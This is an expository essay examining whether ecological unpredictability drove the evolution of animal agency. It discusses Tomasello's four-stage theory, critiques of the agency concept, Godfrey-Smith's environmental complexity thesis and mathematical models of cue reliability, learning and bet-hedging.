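# Does ecological unpredictability drive the evolution of more sophisticated agency?

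## The claim that unpredictability produces agency

In the study of animal behavior, agency is an individual's control of its own behavior. An agent pursues goals, chooses actions based on its situation and uses feedback to correct itself. Some animals do this much more than others, and several theories attribute the difference to how hard it was for their ancestors to predict their surroundings or one another. The most ambitious of these theories comes from Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University who compares great apes with young children.

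Tomasello (2024), in *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), illustrates the claim with a squirrel. Squirrels have evolved to hide nuts, but evolution could not also specify the right spot for a particular nut on a particular afternoon, because that depends on details that never recur in quite the same combination. The squirrel has to assess the situation and decide. Tomasello argues more generally that where a species' niche is too unpredictable across space and time for fixed links between perception and behavior to work well, natural selection favors individuals that assess local conditions and choose for themselves. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, states the premise more broadly, arguing that no organism can be biologically prepared for every contingency it might meet.

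Tomasello judges agency by how much the individual controls its behavior, not by how complex the behavior looks. He grants that anthills and spiders' webs are at least as complex as anything a primate produces, but holds that the individual ant or spider controls little of the process. He accepts that ants, spiders and bees make a few tightly constrained decisions, so a squirrel's agency differs from theirs in degree.

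The argument depends specifically on unpredictability, which is easy to confuse with variability and complexity. Variability is how much conditions differ over time or space, whether or not an animal can foresee the difference. Winter is a large change for a squirrel, but the days shorten before it every year, so an inherited response to day length is enough to prepare for it. Unpredictability is how poorly past conditions and present cues predict what comes next. A squirrel burying a nut, for example, has little evidence of whether a rival will dig it up. Complexity is how many factors affect a decision and how they interact. A good burial site has to be free of roots and hard soil, out of thieves' sight and safe from predators, so finding one would be complex even if none of those conditions ever changed.

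### Feedback and executive control

Tomasello's *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024) takes thermostats and self-driving cars as models of how an agent works. A thermostat has a reference value, say 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room temperature, and a comparator subtracts the reading from the reference value. At 17 degrees the difference is 3, so the comparator switches the furnace on. The furnace warms the room until the difference reaches zero, then goes off. This loop is an example of feedback control, in which a system acts to close the gap between what it senses and its goal.

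If every morning were alike, a timer that ran the furnace from six to eight would work as well as a thermostat. The thermostat does better when someone leaves a window open or a cold front arrives, because it responds to the difference between the actual and set temperatures whatever the cause, so its builder did not have to foresee that cause. The argument that unpredictability produces agency is more or less the same, at least for the first step, with an animal in place of the thermostat and natural selection in place of the builder.

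Animals run many such feedback loops at once. On a single foraging trip, an animal eases its hunger, finds prey, travels to a certain place and moves its legs in certain ways. Tomasello notes that the individual controls some of these levels more than others. Evolution can fix a goal, such as a taste for a new food, and leave the means to the individual, or it can fix the entire loop. *Life in fluctuating environments* gives the example of a lizard that moves into the shade when its body warms up, a genetically encoded response. Feedback alone therefore does not show that an individual is deciding very much. For Tomasello, an agent must also make informed decisions and monitor how its own action is going.

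Some animals have a further level of control above this one, which psychologists call executive control. It consists of the processes that regulate one's own behavior. Many psychologists follow Adele Diamond's typology, which divides it into inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Inhibition means holding back a response that comes readily but is wrong. Working memory means keeping information in mind and working with it, as in mental arithmetic. Cognitive flexibility means switching between tasks, rules or points of view.

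A well-known error in infants shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. An eight-month-old who has found a toy under cloth A and then watches someone put it under cloth B will often search under A again. Most infants search reliably under B only at around eleven months. Weak inhibition could explain the error. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* offers a broader explanation, in which the younger infant sees an opportunity to grasp something and takes it without comparing the two cloths. Tomasello also thinks Diamond's components are different kinds of thing, since inhibition is a process, working memory is a workspace in which processes run, and flexibility is a trait. If so, a good score on an inhibition task is weak evidence that an animal has the whole apparatus.

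### Tomasello's four stages

Tomasello distinguishes four forms of agency on the evolutionary line that leads to humans. He recommends the same sequence to AI researchers in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025). Because the ancestral animals are extinct, he uses living lizards to stand in for early land vertebrates, squirrels for early mammals and chimpanzees for early great apes.

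Goal-directed agents, which came first, have one level of control. It lets them decide whether to perform an action in the situation at hand, and their only form of inhibition is to freeze. Emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a blog essay that follows the book closely, compares a lizard with a nematode worm. The worm moves about, and food either enters its mouth or does not. The lizard has to leave its shelter, pick out one insect and catch it without being eaten. If a snake appears, the lizard stops and makes a new go/no-go decision. Changing local conditions, above all the quick, erratic movements of prey and predators, created the uncertainty that favored this kind of control.

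Where this stage begins is unclear. Tomasello attributes goal-directed agency to the first vertebrates, which were fish, but his evidence comes from lizards. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that there is no reason to start with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways. It also argues that strict boundaries between levels are hard to draw.

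Early mammals added the executive level and became what Tomasello calls intentional agents. Before acting, an intentional agent simulates possible actions and their likely results, compares them, and suppresses the ones it does not choose. A lizard, on this account, never considers two options at once. Tomasello gives the example of a squirrel on a branch that spots a nut on a lower branch and can either jump or go back to the trunk and climb down. The squirrel looks at the nut, then the trunk, then the nut again, which Tomasello takes as a sign that it is weighing the two routes.

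The pressure behind this stage was competition with group mates. *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency* (2023), a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, lists among the new traits of early mammals cognitive abilities for social competition that let an animal plan and then act. Such competition would favor planning, since a rival may take whatever a slower or clumsier animal leaves. The squirrel is a slightly awkward stand-in for these mammals because most tree squirrels forage alone, though they do rob one another's caches.

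In the third stage, great apes became rational agents. They have a second executive level that monitors the first, so an ape can examine a decision it is making or has already made. The evidence for this stage is more specific than for the earlier ones. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews an experiment in which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter put food into one of two opaque tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans chose a tube almost immediately if they had watched the food go in, but bent down and looked inside the tubes first if they had not.

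A simple rule would produce the same behavior: take food you have seen, and search for food you have not. Call therefore ran variations with all four species of great ape. The apes did not look if they had heard the food rattle in one of the tubes, and if the first tube was empty, they chose the other without checking it. They looked more often when the reward was more valuable. In a later study by O'Madagain and colleagues, apes that had already settled on a location received information suggesting that the best food might be elsewhere, and many of them went back to check their first judgment. The simple rule does not easily explain this rechecking, which is the behavior Tomasello calls "rational".

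Tomasello suggests that competition for food was the cause. Ripe fruit comes in clumps that a dominant animal can monopolize, so a subordinate gains by working out what the dominant can see and is likely to do. Chimpanzees have this skill. When Hare and colleagues placed one piece of food in the open and another where only the subordinate could see it, subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often. Tomasello acknowledges that his account of the skill's origin is conjecture, writing that the ecological conditions behind it "are unknown, of course". He uses it to predict that species better at monitoring their own decisions should also be better at reading others, and perhaps face more intense competition for food.

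In the theory, humans are socially normative agents, which have the apes' levels of control plus a feedback loop between individuals. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* contrasts feedback within a person, such as self-control, with feedback between persons, in which partners with a joint goal regulate each other's behavior. If one partner slacks or takes too much, the other protests. Kling, in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, quotes the book's comparison of chimpanzees and young children. A chimpanzee that gets her reward before her partner does takes it and leaves, while a young child in the same position stays with the task until the partner has a reward too.

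Tomasello splits this last stage in two. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he dates the first part to within the last million years, perhaps to half a million years ago. Early humans came to depend on partners for foraging, and the uncertainty they faced was now about the partner. Tomasello compares this to two friends who lose each other after a concert, where each must guess where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go. In the second part, some 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, people came to live in cultural groups that included strangers. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes conventions and norms as ways for such strangers to coordinate. He also reports that other researchers dispute that all this is unique to humans, and find joint commitments and norms in chimpanzees and orangutans too.

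A lizard can do nothing about the uncertainty it faces, but people who follow a convention make themselves easier to predict. The new form of control therefore removes some of the uncertainty that is supposed to have produced it. Dependence on a partner also differs from uncertainty about the partner. Two hunters who could predict each other perfectly would still need each other to bring down an antelope, and selection might favor joint goals for that reason alone.

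Tomasello nevertheless brings the whole sequence under one principle. *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency* concludes that the ecological challenges behind agency "all involve one or another form of unpredictability in the environment". By "environment" he mostly means other creatures, which he considers the most important cause of an agent's uncertainty. This fits the stages fairly well, since even the lizard's trouble comes largely from crickets and snakes. But rivals, partners, prey and strangers are all somewhat unpredictable, so almost any way of life could count in the principle's favor unless someone measures the unpredictability separately.

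The experiments do not provide that measurement. They concern what lizards, squirrels, chimpanzees and children can do, and may well show that these species control their behavior in different ways. But the species also differ in brain size, lifespan, diet and length of childhood, any of which might explain the differences in control. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello states the premise about unpredictability once and then describes the levels of control without tying each to a particular pressure.

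### Whether the word "agency" explains anything

Some biologists doubt that the concept of agency explains anything. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne criticize writers who ascribe agency to all organisms, with or without a nervous system, and who deny that physiological mechanisms or natural selection can explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne see only two kinds of case in which an organism behaves as though it had a goal, and no third kind for "agency" to describe. Either past selection shaped the behavior, which biologists already call adaptation, or the organism represents the goal in its mind, which takes a complex nervous system.

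Behavior alone also doesn't show what the goal is. Every multicellular organism reliably tends toward death, but nobody thinks death is its goal. When the gut bacterium *E. coli* runs short of glucose and lactose is available, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that one can call this a decision, but the word adds nothing to an account of the feedback mechanism that does the switching and the selection that produced the mechanism.

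Tomasello can accept nearly all of this. He defines agency as a feedback control organization of behavior and explicitly denies that it involves a special ingredient. He compares that idea to the *élan vital*, the life force that biologists gave up once they came to see living things as a particular kind of chemical organization. Agency as he understands it consists of evolved feedback mechanisms, so they are not an alternative to it.

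In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball defends the concept of agency along similar lines. He observes that photosynthesis is also nothing more than molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, yet biologists still need the word. We can predict from natural selection that foxes will chase hares and that hares will run, but to predict when a particular hare will turn, or whether a particular fox will decide that the chase is not worth the effort, we have to know how the animal weighs its hunger, the terrain and the distance.

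This seems a good reply, but if agency is just feedback control, *E. coli* has some too. Tomasello needs his further conditions about informed decisions and self-monitoring to exclude it. Those conditions are psychological, and DiFrisco wanted agency to remain a psychological concept. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco still describes it as a psychological concept that people traditionally apply to human behavior, and warns against importing it into biology as a whole. Tomasello does not apply it that broadly, so the two may disagree about little more than whether animals such as lizards and squirrels are agents.

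The objection still requires Tomasello to show that each added level of control predicts something the simpler arrangement would not. The apes that skipped looking into the tubes after hearing the food are a reasonable example. A squirrel's glances between a nut and a trunk are a weaker one, because an animal merely drawn to each in turn might look back and forth in the same way.

### Three claims of different strength

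The claim that unpredictability drives the evolution of agency can mean at least three things, and evidence for a modest version does not by itself support a bolder one.

The most modest claim is that uncertainty favors behavioral flexibility, the ability to change behavior when circumstances change. Supporting it would require a model that shows when flexible individuals leave more offspring than inflexible ones, and populations that evolve under conditions that differ in predictability and as little else as possible. The claim needs qualification, because an animal cannot adjust its behavior to circumstances without a usable cue. It also does not imply anything about brains, since bacteria can flexibly switch from glucose to lactose using a handful of genes.

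A stronger claim is that uncertainty favors larger brains or better executive control. Several established hypotheses are relevant to this claim. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behavior protects animals from environmental change. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, advanced cognition evolved mainly for dealing with other members of one's group. Richard Potts's variability selection hypothesis, which mainly concerns human ancestors, is that shifting habitats favored versatility over adaptation to any one habitat.

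Testing such ideas requires comparing many species, controlling for body size and shared ancestry, and separating unpredictability from mere variability. Even a clear correlation would not establish the direction of causation, since a species that already had a large brain might have been better able to move into a difficult habitat. Brain size is also at best a proxy for executive control, so researchers need to test animals on tasks that require inhibition or working memory. A bigger brain is only one possible adaptation to unpredictability. Birds and mammals whose food supply is unpredictable tend to carry more fat or hoard more food than those with a reliable supply, and neither necessarily requires better executive control.

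The boldest claim, and the one Tomasello's theory needs, is that uncertainty causes transitions to a new organization of control, such as the addition of a level that simulates actions before the animal takes them. Testing this claim first requires a way to distinguish a new organization from an improvement in an old ability. This is difficult because Tomasello, in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, expects each form of agency to have evolved gradually from the one before, and a series of small improvements in inhibition might look much the same from the outside.

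One would then need to show that the uncertainty came before the transition, and that similar uncertainty had similar effects elsewhere. The line of descent from early vertebrates to humans offers only one instance of each transition, which is too few to separate the cause from whatever else was happening at the time. Crows, jays and parrots are the obvious place to look for a second instance. Emptywheel quotes Tomasello as saying that these birds have almost certainly evolved executive skills like those of mammals, in parallel, but he leaves the account of their evolution to others.

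## Mathematical models of when flexibility pays

Whether uncertainty favors flexible behavior depends partly on what an animal gains and loses by adjusting to its circumstances. The animal will sometimes misjudge them, and it has to build and feed the senses and nerves that make adjustment possible. It does better than an animal that always does the same thing only if the benefits of its good adjustments outweigh both drawbacks.

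The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith built a theory of what minds are for around this trade-off. His environmental complexity thesis, stated in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with a complex environment. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why organisms have it, usually because of natural selection, and a complex environment as one with many different states. Complexity in this sense is close to variability and need not involve unpredictability. The biologist Daniel McShea evidently thought the difference mattered, since he titled his 1996 commentary on the book *Unpredictability! and the Function of Mind in Nature*.

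Godfrey-Smith sets two conditions for cognition to be useful. Something that affects the organism's welfare must vary, and it must have a stable relationship to something the organism can sense. A hawk matters to a squirrel that hasn't noticed it, but the squirrel can respond only to signs of the hawk, such as a shadow, a shape or an alarm call. The squirrel would not need to respond if hawks never came, and responding to these signs would not help if they were unrelated to hawks. Seth adds that the thesis makes environmental complexity necessary for cognition, but not sufficient. Godfrey-Smith took much of this from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that inquiry is useful in a world that mixes the regular with the uncertain.

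### When a cue is worth following

The second condition concerns cue reliability, or how closely something an animal can sense tracks the state that matters to it. In the chapter *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), Godfrey-Smith asks when an organism should act on imperfect information and when it should ignore that information and always do the same thing.

Suppose an insect larva lives in ponds that have fish in 30 percent of seasons. The right action is to hide when there are fish and forage in the open when there are none. The larva gets a payoff of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, so a larva that always forages in the open gets 0.7 on average.

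Suppose the water carries a scent that indicates the true state of the pond with probability r, whichever state that is, and that the equipment for smelling it reduces what the larva earns by c. A larva that follows the scent earns r − c, so following it is worthwhile only if r − c is greater than 0.7. A scent that is right 80 percent of the time is worth following if c is 0.05 but not if c is 0.15. A scent that is right 65 percent of the time is not worth following even if c is 0. It carries some information, since the chance that fish are present rises from 30 to 44 percent when the larva smells them, but that is still less than half, so the larva should forage in the open anyway.

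When the two states are equally likely, the pond is as unpredictable as a two-state pond can be, and either fixed action earns 0.5. If the scent carries no information about the state, a larva that follows it is right half the time and earns 0.5 − c. The flexible larva therefore does worse than the rigid one, even though the pond is less predictable than before.

Unpredictability lowers the standard that a cue has to meet from 0.7 + c to 0.5 + c, but it does not supply the cue. Flexibility helps only when the animal can remove some of the uncertainty by looking, smelling or remembering. Any uncertainty that remains hurts flexible and rigid animals alike. Tomasello's squirrel meets this condition because it can inspect the ground before it buries a nut. The principle that unpredictable niches favor individual decisions always requires this condition.

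### When one mistake is worse than the other

The example treats the larva's two mistakes as equally harmful, which is unusual. A real larva that hides when no fish are present misses a meal, while one that forages when fish are present may die. The example also treats the scent's reliability as fixed, although animals can evolve sharper senses. In the chapter *The signal detection model* (1996), Godfrey-Smith addresses both issues with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) extend that approach in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* to study when animals that use information can replace animals that ignore it.

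The model's example is a jellyfish that may or may not have a predator nearby. Only some jellyfish species can detect predators by touch. A jellyfish that ignores information always swims briskly, which protects it from predators but wastes energy when there are none. A jellyfish that uses information flees only if the intensity of the touch it feels exceeds a threshold.

The intensity of the touch follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when there is no predator and y when there is one, so y measures discrimination, or how well the jellyfish's sensors separate the two situations. An unbiased threshold lies halfway between the averages, at y/2. The bias x is the actual threshold minus this midpoint, so the threshold is x + y/2. The jellyfish flees on weak evidence when x is negative and only on strong evidence when x is positive.

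Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With no predator present, the jellyfish stays put with probability Φ(x + y/2). With a predator present, the average touch is stronger by y, so the jellyfish wrongly stays put with probability Φ(x − y/2).

The two types of jellyfish fare differently only when the one that uses information stays put, because otherwise both flee. Let p be the probability that a predator is present. Let b be the benefit of staying put instead of fleeing when there is no predator, and d the damage from staying put when there is one. Let k be the metabolic cost of each unit of discrimination. The jellyfish that uses information does better if

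b(1 − p)Φ(x + y/2) − dpΦ(x − y/2) > ky.

Dividing both sides by dp gives Turner, Morgan and Griffiths's condition:

γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy.

The ratio γ is b(1 − p)/dp, which compares what is at stake when there is no predator with what is at stake when there is one. The rescaled cost κ is k/dp. Since the model assumes always fleeing is the better of the two fixed strategies, γ lies between 0 and 1. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths call γ "complexity". Both mistakes matter about equally when γ is close to 1, but avoiding predators matters far more than anything else when it is close to 0, and they call that environment regular.

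The table shows what the condition implies for fairly poor sensors when y = 1. The last two columns give the left side of the inequality, which must exceed the cost κ.

| Bias | Predators missed | Stays put when safe | Gain at γ = 0.8 | Gain at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (x = 0) | 31% | 69% | 0.245 | −0.170 |
| Toward fleeing (x = −1.5) | 2% | 16% | 0.104 | 0.009 |

Without bias, the jellyfish is right 69 percent of the time in either situation. With free sensors, an unbiased animal has to be right more than 1/(1 + γ) of the time, which is 56 percent when γ is 0.8 and 83 percent when γ is 0.2. The jellyfish clears the lower bar easily and falls well short of the higher one. (The larva's 70 percent comes from the same formula, with γ equal to 0.3/0.7.)

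Bias reverses the result at γ = 0.2. A jellyfish with x = −1.5 flees 84 percent of the time when it is safe, but nearly all of its mistakes are these needless escapes, which do less harm than failing to flee from danger. It still does better than a jellyfish that always flees, though only if its sensors require almost no energy. The best bias at y = 1 is the natural logarithm of γ, or about −1.6, which raises the gain only slightly above that at x = −1.5. At γ = 0.8, a bias this strong is a handicap because the jellyfish misses most of its chances to save energy.

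Turner, Morgan and Griffiths conclude that poor sensors may hinder the origin of cognition less than earlier theory suggested, if mutation supplies a suitable bias along with the sensor. They define cognition broadly enough to include a jellyfish's escape response, so their "transition to cognition" is a move from ignoring cues to using them, a much smaller step than any of Tomasello's.

Their γ is also a poor measure of unpredictability. If predators were present half the time, but missing one was five times as harmful as fleeing for nothing, γ would be only 0.2. The animal would face high uncertainty but have little reason to be flexible.

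In the model, a more dangerous environment can either improve cognition or eliminate it, depending on how well the animals could already detect predators. In one of the paper's examples, predators are present a quarter of the time and become twice as deadly, which lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.43. Always fleeing becomes more advantageous, so a population with crude sensors loses them. But investment in sensors depends on the combined loss from both mistakes, which has risen, so a population that already discriminates well evolves to discriminate even better.

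This also suggests that cognition, once good enough, is hard to lose. In *Natural Selection, Plasticity, and the Rationale for Largest-Scale Trends*, Desmond uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. He expects natural selection to produce a trend toward plasticity over the history of life, because environments inevitably vary. Plasticity is the capacity of one organism to develop or behave differently in different conditions. The larva and the jellyfish give some reason for caution, since variation favors rigidity when it comes without good cues or with very uneven stakes.

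### Change between generations and within a life

An animal's own past can also be a cue. The behavioral ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that natural selection favors learning when conditions differ between generations but hold steady within a single life. If the same berry is nourishing in every generation, selection can produce an innate taste for it. If the nourishing berry changes at random from day to day, an animal can't use yesterday's meal to choose today's.

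The calculation for the larva also applies to learning. Suppose that only one of two kinds of berry is nourishing at any given time, and that over many generations each has been the nourishing one equally often. An inherited preference for one kind is right half the time. If the nourishing berry stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, an animal that relies on yesterday's experience is right 90 percent of the time. If that probability falls to 0.5, yesterday's experience is no better than the inherited preference. In this example, learning helps only if the nourishing berry is unpredictable across generations but predictable from day to day. Learning can also be useful when the right answers never change, because an animal may face more problems than it can inherit answers to.

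Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019), in *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, find the same pattern in models of development. A young animal should use its early experience to settle on an adult form and then stop adjusting if conditions vary across generations but are completely stable within a life. If conditions change within its life, it should give more weight to recent experience and remain able to adjust. They distinguish such changes in conditions from the reliability of a cue when the animal senses it. For example, smoke can be an imperfect sign of fire even in a forest where the risk of fire never changes.

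Whether an environment counts as steady depends on how long the animal lives. Weather that persists for a few months spans several generations of house flies but only a small part of an elephant's life. Conditions tend to persist longer at sea than on land, so a young marine animal can generally predict its adult surroundings better than a young land animal can. Temperature also tends to persist more than rainfall.

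Biologists seldom measure any of this for the species they study. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite a review by Uller and colleagues of 58 experimental studies on how parents' experience alters their offspring's development. Such effects can prepare offspring for the conditions they will face only if conditions in one generation resemble those in the next. Just 7 of the studies gave or cited data on whether the two were similar in the wild.

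Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, tested the argument about timescales by simulating evolution. Each population had 1,000 foragers, each with a neural network of ten nodes. The network received a cue, such as the color of a food item, and estimated how nourishing the item was. Offspring inherited their parent's network with occasional mutations.

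Four of the connections in the network could also change during life. In each learning step, the forager sampled one item at random, found out how nourishing it was and adjusted those four connections in proportion to its error. After it finished learning, it began to forage, and at each step it saw five items and ate the one its network rated highest. Foragers that gathered more energy left more offspring. They gathered none while learning, so they missed a meal with every learning step.

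In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, the relationship between cues and food quality changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations, by a small, medium or large amount. Conditions stayed constant within each lifetime, so the simulations assume the within-lifetime stability in Stephens's argument rather than testing it.

When conditions changed slightly every 100 generations, natural selection kept inherited preferences up to date. Foragers that could not learn chose as well as those that could, gathered more food because they started eating at once, and eventually replaced the learners. When conditions changed a lot every generation, foragers without learning did no better than if they had chosen at random, getting about 41 percent of the energy in the best item on offer. Learning persisted under these conditions. In populations that faced a change every generation and could evolve the length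 of the learning period, the median length was about 17 steps.

Learning is useful only if life is long enough to make up for the time it takes. Twenty learning steps take up 4 percent of a life of 500 steps but 40 percent of a life of 50 steps. Short-lived foragers more often lost the ability to learn, especially where inherited preferences could roughly keep up with change. Those that kept it used fewer learning steps than long-lived foragers, but spent a larger share of their lives on them and made worse choices afterwards.

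Other results give less support to the idea that unpredictability drives sophistication. Environmental change determined whether learning was worth having, but where learning survived, the rate and size of the changes made little difference to how long foragers spent on it or how well they chose. This may not be true of larger brains, since a network of ten nodes perhaps has little room for improvement. Kozielska and Weissing also tried an environment in which only a narrow range of cues went with good food. They expected stronger selection for learning because mistakes were more harmful, but learning evolved less readily, probably because most of the items a forager sampled were nearly worthless and gave it little information about which cues went with good food.

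The simulations are better evidence about when animals keep the ability to learn than about how they first evolve it. A forager with a random network gains nothing from learning at first, so selection may remove the learning period before it becomes useful. Kozielska and Weissing avoided this by giving every forager 20 learning steps for the first 10,000 generations and only then letting the number evolve. In some runs, however, populations lost the ability to learn and later evolved it again.

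Biologists have tested some of these predictions by breeding fruit flies for many generations in environments that differ in how reliable experience is.

### Learning from others

Uncertainty takes several forms, and they do not all have the same effect. This is clearest for social learning, or learning from others. Matthew Turner, Cristina Moya and colleagues (2023), in *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, simulated individuals that repeatedly chose among several behaviors, one of which was rewarded more often than the rest. All of them learned by trial and error. Some also began life with estimates of how rewarding each behavior was, copied from a successful member of the previous generation, while the others began with no information. Each population started with about equal numbers of each kind, and the simulation ran until only one kind was left.

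Matthew Turner and colleagues varied four sources of uncertainty: how often the best behavior changed between generations, how many behaviors there were, how similar their payoffs were, and how many chances an individual had to learn in its lifetime. Social learning won less often when the best behavior changed more often, because the previous generation's knowledge was more likely to be out of date. It won more often when there were more behaviors to choose from, and with many it could win even if the best behavior was more likely than not to change in each generation. With ten options, trial and error takes a long time, so even unreliable advice is a useful starting point. Out-of-date advice also does less harm when there are many options. With only two, advice to stick with the old behavior steers the learner away from the one that now works best.

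Shorter lives usually favored social learning too, since they left less time for trial and error. Similar payoffs between behaviors had no consistent effect. They made the best behavior harder to identify but also less advantageous, so selection in either direction was weak.

This bears on Tomasello's account of humans, in which uncertainty about partners and strangers led people to rely on one another and on a shared culture. In this model, a changing world and a very large number of options both create uncertainty, but they have opposite effects on how much individuals should rely on others' knowledge. We therefore can't tell whether greater uncertainty should have made human ancestors rely more on one another's knowledge unless we know what kind of uncertainty they faced.

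### Bet-hedging

If there are no usable cues, natural selection may favor individuals that don't respond to their environment. One such outcome is bet-hedging, in which a lineage has lower average success but its success varies less from one generation to the next.

Suppose a specialist's numbers triple in a good year and fall to a fifth in a bad one, while a generalist's grow by a factor of 1.2 in either. Good and bad years are equally common, and nothing indicates which is coming. The specialist's average factor is (3 + 0.2)/2, or 1.6, which is higher than the generalist's 1.2. But populations grow by multiplication, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, which for two years is the square root of the product of their factors. The specialist's is √(3 × 0.2), or about 0.77, and the generalist's is 1.2. If each starts with 1,000 individuals and five of the next ten years are good,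 the specialist ends with about 78 and the generalist with about 6,200.

A sufficiently reliable cue could change this. Suppose a third lineage lives as specialists when a cue predicts a good year and as generalists when it predicts a bad one, and the cue is right 60 percent of the time. The lineage's arithmetic average is 1.54, well above the generalist's. But if the cue misleads every member in the same year, its geometric mean is only about 1.10, so the generalist still does better in the long run. The cue has to be right about 66 percent of the time for following it to beat living as a generalist. In this case, unpredictability means that flexible behavior needs a more reliable cue than the arithmetic average would suggest.

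A lineage can also hedge by diversifying. If a parent makes a random quarter of its offspring specialists and the rest generalists, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.65 in good years and 0.95 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of about 1.25. This is higher than for either pure type and requires no information. Desert plants that leave some seeds dormant each year do something similar.

Bet-hedging makes most sense when a bad year strikes the whole population at once. If each individual has its own good or bad luck, some members of a lineage do well every year, and the ordinary average payoff becomes a better guide to long-run success. In simulations by Matthew Turner and colleagues, social learners died out under some conditions even though a population made up entirely of them would have earned more than one with none. Several changes in quick succession had left all of them with outdated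 information.

An unpredictable environment can thus produce a flexible decision-maker, a cautious generalist or a plant that spreads its risk. Tomasello's theory needs to explain why early vertebrates and mammals became flexible decision-makers. The most plausible explanation is that their senses already gave them good cues about things that changed within minutes, such as where an insect had landed or whether a snake was near.

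### Objections to the environmental complexity thesis

Critics of Godfrey-Smith have questioned whether the outside environment is the right place to look for an explanation and whether it is independent of the organism. Sober (1997), a philosopher of biology, turned the thesis into a question in *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* He cites works that point to rival explanations, including Motoo Kimura's book on neutral evolution, in which changes spread by chance, and papers by Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey that trace primate intelligence to social life.

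Models that weigh the advantages of flexibility against its disadvantages cannot easily rule out chance as the reason it evolved. Such a model can show that a flexible jellyfish would have done better, but not that flexible jellyfish exist because of that advantage. A defender of the thesis can reply that eyes and nervous systems use too much energy to spread and persist by luck. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths note that a blowfly's retina alone uses 8 percent of its energy.

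Robin Dunbar, who developed the hypothesis that primates evolved large brains to cope with social life, also raised the social objection. In his review of the book for Times Higher Education, he complained that Godfrey-Smith paid far too little attention to this hypothesis. Godfrey-Smith could answer that, under his definitions, other animals are part of an animal's environment, and they vary. But "environment" would then cover nearly everything outside the animal's skin, which makes the thesis harder to test, as Tomasello's broad use of the word also does.

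*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) describes a proposal by Fred Keijzer and colleagues that the first neurons coordinated the contractions of an animal's own body, before outside conditions and senses to detect them became important. Almost every organism with muscles also has neurons, which fits this view. If it is right, the earliest step toward controlled behavior owed little to unpredictable surroundings. Spurrett sees Keijzer's proposal and Godfrey-Smith's as differing mainly in emphasis, and combines them by saying that cognition coordinates an agent's capacities with one another and, where necessary, with the outside world. Godfrey-Smith has since worked with Keijzer on a joint account of early nervous systems.

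The philosopher Mark Bedau's *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (1996) argues that organisms make much of the environment to which they adapt. In his example, deliberately more modest than beavers building dams, simple agents search for food on a grid. The food never moves or runs out, and the agents cannot sense one another and can only move and eat. But only one agent can occupy a square at a time, so each move changes which squares are open to the agent's neighbors, and their moves change which squares are open to it. Because access to food depends on which squares are open, even these agents alter their own environment just by moving.

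Bedau objects that Godfrey-Smith's model of plasticity leaves this out. The model treats the environment as fixed and has each organism face it alone, as the larva faces its pond in the example above. Kevin Laland, John Odling-Smee and Marcus Feldman later developed a general theory of how organisms modify their surroundings, a process they call niche construction. They defend the theory against critics in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (2005).

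Godfrey-Smith accepts that organisms change their surroundings. He counts it as construction when an organism alters something outside itself, as a beaver does, but not when it only changes what matters to it, as an animal does when it evolves resistance to a poison. Seth reports that, in answer to the broader worry, Godfrey-Smith concedes that the organism helps determine which features of the world are relevant to it, but bets that those features will still explain other things about the organism.

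Treating unpredictability as fixed looks reasonable for winters and tides. It is riskier for the pressures that Tomasello considers most important, which come from other animals. Prey that dodge erratically make life unpredictable for predators, but their dodging is itself a response to predators. Unpredictability is then partly a product of the behavior it is supposed to explain, so a model that holds it fixed cannot show which came first or how far the process will go.

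Other animals can also make cues misleading. A reed warbler would benefit from recognizing a cuckoo's egg in its nest, but cuckoos have evolved eggs that closely resemble the warbler's own. Spurrett uses the egg as an example of a difference that matters greatly to an animal but is hard to detect. Spurrett also discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between environments where the available cues have a complicated relationship to what matters to an animal and hostile ones where others actively deceive it. The warbler can do better by combining several cues, such as whether it has begun to lay and whether it has recently seen a cuckoo. Competition may thus favor more elaborate information processing, as Tomasello supposes, but a good enough deceiver could also make a cue so unreliable that it is better to ignore it.

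### From flexible behavior to new forms of control

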